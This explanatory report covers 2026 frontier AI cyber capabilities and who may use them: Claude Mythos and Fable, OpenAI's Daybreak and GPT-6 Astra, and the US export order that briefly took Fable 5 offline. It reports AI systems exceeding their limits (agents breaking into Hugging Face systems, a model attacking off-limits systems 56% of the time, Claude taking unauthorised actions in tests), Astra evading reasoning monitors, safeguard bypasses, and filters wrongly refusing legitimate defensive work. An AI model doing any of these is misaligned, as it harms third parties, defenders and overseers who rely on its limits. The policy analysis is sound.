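Under the voluntary scheme of the early 1980s, authors sent such papers to the NSA. Anthropic instead chose its own outside readers and gave them two weeks, which was enough to establish that nobody needed to change a system urgently. Two weeks might have been too short if the readers had found a practical attack, since organisations take years to replace their encryption.

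Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers, and another on a reduced version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither affected any system in production. When Anthropic published further attacks in November, nobody could yet use those against a working system either.

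### The discoveries that remain unpublished

In the same week as the lattice papers, US officials urged organisations to change their encryption faster because of other, unpublished discoveries about cryptography in use today. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from the lattice papers, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, 2026). The US officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Amazon, Apple, OpenAI and other companies joined the NSA in calling for a fast move to post-quantum encryption, according to *Anthropic's Lattice Findings* (Chowdhary, 2026).

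There is a good argument for treating the two differently. Publishing the lattice attack gives criminals nothing they can currently use, and it lets cryptographers look for stronger versions while NIST still has time to add alternatives. A weakness in encryption now in use could help attackers much more, and defenders would respond slowly because they would have to replace equipment and software all over the world. Shevlane and Dafoe described a similar problem with master-key locks, which were slow to replace once the flaw was published.

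Defenders can also act on the officials' warning without knowing what the flaw is, because the replacement encryption already exists. The DNA suppliers, by contrast, needed examples of the altered proteins to improve their software. There were few enough suppliers for Microsoft to approach privately, whereas nobody could privately brief everyone who uses encryption.

Withholding the details still has drawbacks. Attackers learn from a public warning that there is something to find, much as the government's lawsuit against *The Progressive* confirmed that Howard Morland's bomb design was essentially right. Secrecy may also not last long when AI models can do this kind of research. A rival laboratory might make the same discovery with its own model, and so might one of its customers if it offered that model online.

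Outsiders also cannot check the officials' judgement, because the evidence behind the call for a faster change is not public. An organisation deciding how much to spend on the switch has to take the officials' word. By contrast, any cryptographer who doubts CIRG's assessment of the lattice attack can read the papers and publish a different assessment.

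## How developers decide who may use cyber-capable models

Anthropic could publish its lattice attack because nobody was yet able to use it. It had earlier restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at breaking into software. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations and said it did not plan a general release.

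### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's security ability to its general coding skill, since a model that can modify complex software can also find its flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the model had already found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that only the most skilled human security researchers could surpass the model at finding and exploiting flaws. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic published a 244-page account of the model, its first for a model with no commercial release.

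The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, checked some of this independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which is capture-the-flag exercises, where a model must break into a prepared system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

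Those exercises test one skill at a time, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps to take it over, and AISI estimated that a human would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial site. It got stuck in the site's ordinary computer systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

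Both networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of Claude Mythos, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI had estimated in February that models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both companies' models had since exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By withholding Mythos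 Preview, Anthropic could probably give defenders some extra months, but not years.

Anthropic wanted to give defenders that time. It thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In a statement quoted by the vendor WaveSpeedAI, it said its eventual goal was for users to deploy models of this class safely and at scale. Meanwhile, selected organisations in its Project Glasswing would use the model to find and repair flaws in important software.

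Besides Anthropic, the launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the hardware makers Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Beyond the credits, participants would pay $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

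Anthropic described the partners as responsible for infrastructure that billions of people depend on. That explains why it chose Microsoft, but other organisations could not tell from the description whether they qualified. For example, a small company may write a component that thousands of banks use, and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. All eleven outside launch partners were American, so other governments had reason to worry about depending on US companies for their defence.

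A week later, OpenAI criticised this approach in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), without naming Anthropic. The company said it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised to use clear, objective criteria instead. OpenAI was Anthropic's competitor and had its own access programme to promote. On the same day, it restricted a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

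People excluded from Anthropic's project can still benefit from it, which weakens the complaint about exclusion. When Apple or Microsoft repairs a flaw, its customers get the repair through an ordinary update and don't need the model. Anthropic also promised to share what it learned. It later expanded the project to about 150 companies and institutions in 15 countries, according to Emerging Pictures' *Cybersecurity Experts Warn US Ban on Anthropic’s Most Advanced AI Models*. But updates help only users of the software that participants examined, and maintainers outside the project had to search for flaws with weaker tools.

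### The same model with and without filters

On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a model of the same class in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 went to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, including the Glasswing partners. According to Axios, Anthropic said it would provide Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

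Both versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, accepted the same kinds of input and could work at the same levels of effort. *Behold Mythos!* lists only one difference in their features, which is that Fable 5 alone had safety classifiers, programs that check for signs of misuse. Fable 5's safeguards blocked high-risk requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* calls Mythos 5 the version without safeguards, but Axios reported that Anthropic had lifted only some of them.

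Anthropic kept this arrangement for the next versions. Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, refuses high-risk requests or passes them to one of the company's less capable Opus models, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the personal website mythos.one. Mythos 5.1 relaxes those safeguards for vetted users.

Filtering by subject is much more precise than OpenAI's method with GPT-2 in 2019, which was to publish small versions that were worse at everything. A Fable 5 user got the full model for ordinary programming and lost access only to the blocked subjects. But public safety depended on the filters. The Center for AI Safety pointed out that if people could easily get around them, Fable would present the same risks that had led Anthropic to withhold the unrestricted version. Three days after the release, a US government order led Anthropic to take both models offline.

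The filters also blocked legitimate work. Many security researchers complained that Fable refused so many of their requests that it was of little use for defence, Emerging Pictures reported. Anthropic and OpenAI both dealt with this by checking who was asking.

### Verified access at OpenAI

OpenAI started its programme first, in February 2026, when it launched the model GPT-5.3-Codex together with a pilot scheme described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). The scheme was meant to help security professionals whose legitimate requests looked just like an attacker's. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as those for help stealing passwords, and used classifiers to look for suspicious activity. It expected these measures to hinder some legitimate security work.

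Under the pilot, individuals who verified their identity through an automated check would meet fewer obstacles. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only group. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the pilot to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and adding tiers for people willing to provide further evidence that they were defenders.

OpenAI reorganised the higher access levels as Daybreak on 10 August. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommended for most defenders, covers work such as reviewing code, studying malware and responding to attacks. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security, which approved organisations can use to test whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes an even more capable model, introduced in November, which Red organisations need separate approval to use.

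By 30 November, any adult, company or government could apply for Blue. OpenAI might ask applicants about their organisation, security skills and planned work. It also considered how much an applicant could strengthen the wider field of cybersecurity. This last criterion is far from the objective criteria OpenAI had promised in April, because an unknown researcher has no obvious way to show that they meet it, while a large security company does.

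Approved users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not pass their access on to customers. Individuals had until 1 September to set up a physical security key, a small device that makes an account much harder to take over.

Blue approval helps individuals less on the newest models. It reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models, but on GPT-6 Astra it does so only within an organisation that also has Red approval. On GPT-6.2 Astra, users need Red approval, which individuals cannot apply for, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

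### Verified access at Anthropic

Anthropic tightened its filters in April, when security researchers found that its programming tool, Claude Code, blocked work it had allowed days earlier. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that several people who wrote exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) had run into the same error. On 16 April, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 with classifiers that scanned requests before the model could answer. Users who thought the classifiers had wrongly blocked them could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program.

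Anthropic blocked two categories of activity. Prohibited uses were those with almost no honest purpose, such as writing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. High-risk dual uses were activities such as exploiting a flaw, which defenders also need to do. Approval unblocked only the high-risk dual uses.

The program first offered a single level of access. Since October it has had three, which apply to the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. The table compares these with OpenAI's levels, as both companies described them around the start of December.

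| Level | Who can apply | What approval allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, checking reported flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised high-risk tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
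| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals, companies and governments | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol and earlier models |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra, and the use of GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red organisations | OpenAI's most capable security model |

The evidence an applicant needs depends on the level of access. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual must have a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work. Applicants for Defense Access must also protect their accounts with a second login step besides a password and, at least every seven days, replace the keys that let their programs connect to the model. Anthropic is tightening both requirements on 15 December.

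Red Team Access requires evidence of professional standing. A testing firm can qualify for consideration with one recognised credential, such as a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one can instead submit several items, including a business registration at least a year old, proof that two testers hold professional certificates, and either a client reference or a redacted test report. Applicants can prepare for these requirements, though meeting them doesn't guarantee approval. The requirements also give small firms a way to be considered, which Project Glasswing did not clearly offer.

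Anthropic reviews each applicant for Specialized Access in depth with the US government, and applicants must show what they cannot do with the tier below. Anthropic moved existing Glasswing members into Specialized Access without making them reapply for current models.

In October, Anthropic also explained why it might turn an organisation down. It may be unable to confirm who the applicant is, or the applicant's main business may have little to do with cyber defence. Anthropic considers whether the laws where the applicant operates could force the applicant to hand over its access. It is more cautious with organisations that mainly serve armed forces, intelligence services or police. These concerns are sensible, but the last two require political judgements about governments, and Anthropic has an interest in staying on good terms with some of those governments.

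Even so, access has widened a great deal since April, when only about 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview. By December, an independent researcher with an identity document and a paid account could apply to use a newer Mythos model for defensive work.

Anthropic and OpenAI both want to see what approved users do. Some customers have zero data retention, which means the provider does not store their requests and answers. In April, organisations with this arrangement could not use the ordinary application form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*. Anthropic now requires data retention for the program, although organisations that already have an exemption for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it for internal work. It is also preparing a system that would let eligible organisations store the data on cloud computers they control. OpenAI does not include zero data retention with Daybreak approval,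 and it warned in April that its most permissive models might not be available to customers with that arrangement.

The companies need these records to catch an approved user who turns to crime. But the records may also describe flaws that a security team has not yet fixed in its own systems, so the team has to trust the provider to keep the records safe.

### One researcher's application

*I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) shows how the process worked in its first weeks. Helton is a security researcher who does red teaming, which is attacking an organisation with its permission to find weaknesses. In April, Helton asked Claude Code to help look for interesting patterns in the new configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that run when programmers record changes to their code. The system blocked the request as a violation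 of Anthropic's usage policy and linked to the application form.

Helton applied and was approved a few days later. The approval covered dual-use security work, but some activities, such as writing ransomware, remained off limits. Helton was not impressed with the vetting and found that the system did not reliably enforce the remaining limits. This is one person's experience of an early version, but in it the program erred both by blocking a fairly ordinary question and by later giving an approved user more freedom than Anthropic intended.

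Helton compared the program to the checks banks must make on their customers. A bank confirms each customer's identity, learns that customer's normal activity, and examines risky customers more closely. Banks do this partly because American law can hold them liable for ignoring signs of crime. Helton wondered whether AI companies were preparing for similar liability, and doubted that weak checks would help them much in court.

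Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026) granted another applicant approval in September on much the same terms. The approval covered one account and only the uses the applicant had described, and Anthropic reserved the right to narrow or revoke it. Under the December rules, someone in Helton's position could apply as an individual for Defense Access, and the target for a decision was two days. For the more offensive work that red teams do, Helton would have to apply through an organisation, however good their individual record.

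### Mistaken refusals and appeals

The companies acknowledge that their filters stop honest users, but it is hard to tell how often. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models in August, but gave no figure. A writer for AppSec Santa (2026) asked Claude Code for help studying malware that attacked Claude Code users, and the system blocked the request. Defenders who work closest to real attacks are the most likely to be blocked, so an average over all users would understate the problem for them.

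In *Path to Astra* (2026), published ahead of GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also said that safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, but it did not estimate how much. A company could measure this by having independent experts review a random sample of blocked requests. Without such a measurement, customers and regulators cannot tell how much the stricter safeguards hinder defenders.

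An appeal may concern one blocked request or a person's access to the whole programme. Both companies provide some help with single requests, though each reviews its own filter. Anthropic's approved users can fill in a form to have its staff examine a block. OpenAI's users can send its support team the exact error message and a brief description of the task with sensitive details removed.

Someone refused access altogether has fewer options. In August, OpenAI said that its verification did not "support retries or appeals". Support staff could neither change a result nor explain it. That month OpenAI also admitted that a technical problem in its verification had led it to remove some individual users' access. It apologised and invited those it had e-mailed to apply again under the current requirements, with no promise of approval.

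Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days and advises them to provide stronger evidence. This is better than a final refusal, especially since Anthropic publishes lists of acceptable evidence, but nobody outside the company reviews the application. Anthropic may also withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A researcher who thinks Anthropic has mistaken an authorised test for an attack would be asking the same company to reconsider.

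Inventors under American secrecy orders could at least appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though this rarely helped. Developers' access schemes work much faster, and a refused applicant can keep using the ordinary models or try a competitor. This makes a wrong refusal less serious, as long as the competitor offers a similar model and does not refuse the applicant for the same reason.

### The release of the GPT-6 Astra models

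OpenAI faced a harder release decision in August. Its tests suggested that GPT-6 Astra might reach the "Critical" level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find unknown flaws of every severity and turn them into working exploits, in many well-protected critical systems, without human help.
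- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when somebody gives it only a general goal.

OpenAI concluded from automated tests and expert assessments that Astra was its first Critical model. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate assessments, experts watched it break through the defences of a well-protected browser and gain full control of a well-protected operating system.

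This criterion was clear and had strong evidence behind it, but it measured only the danger. OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough, and its judgement that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm was more general. The model refused 91.5% of the test requests, so about one in twelve got past its own refusals. OpenAI also had classifiers and a team that looked for misuse, and it made Astra more cautious with accounts it considered risky. The refusal rate alone does not measure how well these safeguards work together.

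OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. During an earlier test, OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face's systems. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security and held back certain larger training runs until late August. In tests based on that incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack off-limits systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at evading the systems that monitor its reasoning, at least when testers told it to try. Such evasion would weaken a release that relies heavily on monitoring.

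OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in the Daybreak programme. Paying ChatGPT customers and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ordinary users could have it review code for security, but the safeguards blocked more dangerous tasks such as creating exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers could use its advanced security abilities at launch. OpenAI said it would then extend these abilities through Daybreak Blue, but by the end of November Blue users could get them only within an organisation approved for Red.

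OpenAI also rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical, its highest category of cyber danger, but it released the model more quickly, with the most dangerous uses blocked. On 17 November, paying individuals, companies and universities could use it straight away in OpenAI's work and programming tools, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). This was seven months after Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for the public. Developers could connect their own programs to GPT-6.2 Astra for $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of what Glasswing participants had paid for Mythos Preview.

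### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. It had also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The release pause did not affect existing products, and approved users could still get Mythos 5.2 in early December.

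Anthropic had paused some training earlier in the year, after Claude took unauthorised actions in tests. At that time it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The release pause is voluntary, so the company can end it when it chooses. If Anthropic published similar criteria for the misuse filters, outsiders could check whether it had ended the release pause because the filters were better or because a competitor was gaining customers.

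### Expertise and commercial interest

A developer is well placed to find out what its model can do. It can run the model without safeguards for weeks, watch how it works through a problem, and bring in experts to test it on real software. OpenAI delayed the launch of Astra because of the danger, and a developer has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger so much that it must delay a launch. AISI's tests of Mythos Preview supported the main points of Anthropic's account, but could not confirm Anthropic's comparison of the model with the best human experts. The developer can also repair a faulty filter faster than any outside body.

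A developer's judgement is less reliable when it decides how much risk the public should accept, because it receives the revenue from a release while most of the damage from a successful attack would fall on hospitals, companies and others who never chose the model. According to The Next Web, Anthropic filed confidentially for a share offering on 1 June, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion, and released Fable 5 eight days later. A company can have a great deal of money at stake when it assesses its own safeguards, though the timing doesn't show that investors influenced this release.

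Restriction can also be profitable. Describing a model as too dangerous to sell advertises its capabilities, as critics said of GPT-2. Glasswing gave Anthropic close ties with some of the world's largest buyers of AI, and three of the launch partners, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also offered the model through their cloud services. Anthropic had good security reasons to choose these partners, since they run software that billions of people use. But it might have chosen much the same companies for commercial reasons, so the list alone doesn't show which motive was stronger.

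The conflict is more direct for firms that sell security products. OpenAI markets its own tool, Daybreak Defense Factory, which continuously scans customers' code and prepares repairs. The company does not let ordinary Daybreak users build its models' extra abilities into products for their own customers, and directs those who want to do so to a separate partner programme. Anthropic requires approval for each outside service or product, and in December it was not yet accepting applications for products in which customers could give the model their own instructions. These rules make sense for security, because an approved firm could otherwise pass the abilities to anyone. They also let an AI company decide which potential competitors may use its best technology.

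## The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Anthropic decided who could use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the US government overruled it three days after their release. Officials have said little publicly about their reasons. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaked letters, unnamed sources and Anthropic, and these accounts conflict on some important points.

### From release to shutdown

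Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. It had told the government about the date several times and heard no objection, according to a company source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A person close to Anthropic said in a Reuters story published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), that the government had helped to test Fable 5 and approved its release.

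Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the finding with the White House and then with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up during a call about something else and told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading laboratory's models. A source in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) said instead that Amazon was answering a request from the administration. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called officials.

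On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss a response. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the government had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof". Officials then asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the models.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. One official described hours of talks beginning early on Friday. A person close to Anthropic said officials first asked for its chief executive, Dario Amodei, at about noon. A company source told Axios that a call at 1 p.m. gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reports that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the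 models, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

Anthropic almost certainly could not have fixed the problem in ninety minutes, since it did not announce a fix until 18 days later. But it could have paused access while it investigated, and chose not to. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that a pause would have prevented the order.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter arrived early that evening. Until further notice, Anthropic would need a licence to provide either model abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had cut off every user's access to both models.

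### Why everyone lost access

Under US export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lutnick's letter covered deemed exports, so blocking connections from abroad would not have been enough to comply.

According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order also took effect immediately, and the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing the model's answers to a foreigner, so the answers could still have reached foreigners even with a perfect nationality check.

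Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted Fable 5 withdrawn for Americans too, and used export law knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the model down. Their request earlier that day supports this, because they wanted the models taken offline for Americans and foreigners alike.

A narrower order was possible. When Lutnick relaxed the restrictions two weeks later, he listed organisations that could use Mythos 5 and included their foreign employees. Anthropic then needed to know only which organisation a user worked for, and it already had that information.

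### The negotiations

Anthropic's technical staff travelled to Washington that weekend and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June. By Tuesday the talks had stalled, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no company knows how to build. By Thursday the two sides were discussing a deal that included a shared way to judge how dangerous a bypass was.

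On Friday 26 June, Lutnick wrote that he had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for some trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The letter freed more than 100 American companies and government agencies from the licence requirement, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). It also let Anthropic's foreign employees use the model again. Fable 5 remained restricted. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because the government trusted the people who would use it.

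Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on Tuesday 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

### Two accounts of the evidence

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science and technology advisers, gave the fullest public defence of the order in a post on 13 June. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) describes the post. The table compares Anthropic's account with Sacks's and with what another official told Axios about rival models.

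| | Officials | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What the bypass exposed | Mythos's unrestricted cyber capabilities, which Fable 5's safeguards should have blocked | A few minor flaws that people already knew about and, in one case, code showing how to exploit a flaw |
| Other companies' models | Not a national security threat, because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set | Able to produce the same results, as were Anthropic's own weaker models |
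| Friday's talks | Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw the model | The government offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass |

Sacks was describing what a bypass might make possible, while Anthropic was describing what this one had done, so both could be partly right. A bypass that had so far exposed only minor flaws might have exposed worse ones if somebody had kept trying.

Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic named, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit demonstration. These results are good evidence that the examples were harmless, but Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they are weaker evidence of what the technique might have achieved against harder targets.

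The Commerce Department shut down a model over its safeguards, but Anthropic reported that the department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had examined the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Katie Moussouris, who runs the company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee, read Amazon's report because Anthropic asked for her opinion. She believed she was the only outside expert to have seen it. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that the report showed ordinary defensive work and no real bypass, and that blocking such work would weaken the model for defenders. She thought the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed. Anthropic's new filter does block the technique more than 99% of the time, but she was right that blocking it would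 weaken the model, because the filter also stops more harmless requests during routine programming.

On 14 June, 54 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, and about 100 had signed by the next day, according to *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (Poireault, 2026). They argued that Mythos-class models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris said that her fellow signatories had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is better evidence about AI models in general than about this bypass. Their argument also applies better to finding individual flaws than to carrying out whole attacks, since the UK AI Security Institute had found in May that Mythos outperformed GPT-5.5 at taking over simulated networks.

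Nobody has published Amazon's report, the NSA's opinion of it or any government assessment of the two models, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials knew of something worse than Anthropic described.

### How the government decided

Officials gave several reasons for the order. Sacks said it would end once Anthropic fixed the bypass. In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, but he gave no supporting facts. Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had not mentioned this when they discussed the bypass.

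Each reason called for a different remedy. Anthropic could repair a filter, but it could not make the government's computers more secure. Without a published threshold, the company could not know which problem it had to solve.

The letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company that it needs a licence, without making a general rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, as S&P Global (2026) reported. When members asked whether his bureau had done the evaluation, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department.

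Kessler also confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision, and said the rules did not require them to. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review export licence applications. The Commerce Department could therefore impose a worldwide licence requirement with less consultation than it would normally need for a single licence application.

About a day passed between Jassy's warning and Lutnick's letter. That is very little time to evaluate a new finding, although the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and may have been relying on older work. In the hydrogen bomb case, officials took nine days to go to court and then had to persuade a judge. Lutnick did not need a judge's approval, and Anthropic had no hearing before the letter, only telephone calls with people who had already met to plan their response.

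After the order, Anthropic's formal route was to apply for a licence from the department that had imposed it. On 18 June, four members of the US House of Representatives (2026), from both parties, sent Lutnick twelve questions. They asked what criteria he would use to grant a licence or lift the order, who would decide, whether the department had tested rival models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had received the facts and a chance to fix the problem. In August, a letter from the US Senate (2026) still described the national security concern behind the order as "undisclosed". Its signatories nonetheless wrote that the government could not be passive about such models.

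The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* (2026) proposes requiring officials to write down their findings before issuing such an order, send them to Congress within 48 hours, and let the order lapse after thirty days unless new evidence justifies renewing it. Of these requirements, the written finding would have helped Anthropic most, because the company could have answered one stated case instead of several. The thirty-day limit would not have ended this order sooner, though it might have strengthened Anthropic's position in the talks.

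### What Anthropic agreed to

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to do three things:

- look for security risks and deal with them before they cause harm
- work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick kept the power to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The second commitment goes well beyond the two models in the original order, and he could hold Anthropic to it without making any rule for its competitors.

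Anthropic said that, under the arrangement, it will give officials early access to any new model that significantly advances abilities that matter to national security, and to the model's safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release. It will also quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. The company said that the same rules should apply to every leading developer and that regulation should make them permanent.

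Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right, since weaker models could do the same things.

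A scale like this would have given both sides something specific to argue about in June. But the companies drafting it sell or host the models it would be used to rate, and it covers how a developer responds but not when the government may act. Lutnick has not published his own threshold.

### Retaliation or security

Many critics suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year the company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before applied to an American business. Anthropic is challenging the label in court.

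The order also singled out Anthropic, although experts said that rival models could do what Amazon had reported. A reviewer's politics have no bearing on whether a safeguard works, but according to Kahn (2026), an unnamed source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, whom officials saw as a "radical Democrat".

Sacks denied any link with the earlier disputes, and officials did have reasons to worry about Mythos. According to Senator Mark Warner, the NSA's director told him on 11 June that in an authorised test Mythos had broken into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. TechSpot reported Warner's account, citing *The Economist*. The account is third-hand, and it concerns Mythos used by approved testers, not Fable 5 with its filters on. But an official who had heard it might well have panicked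 at a report that the filters were failing.

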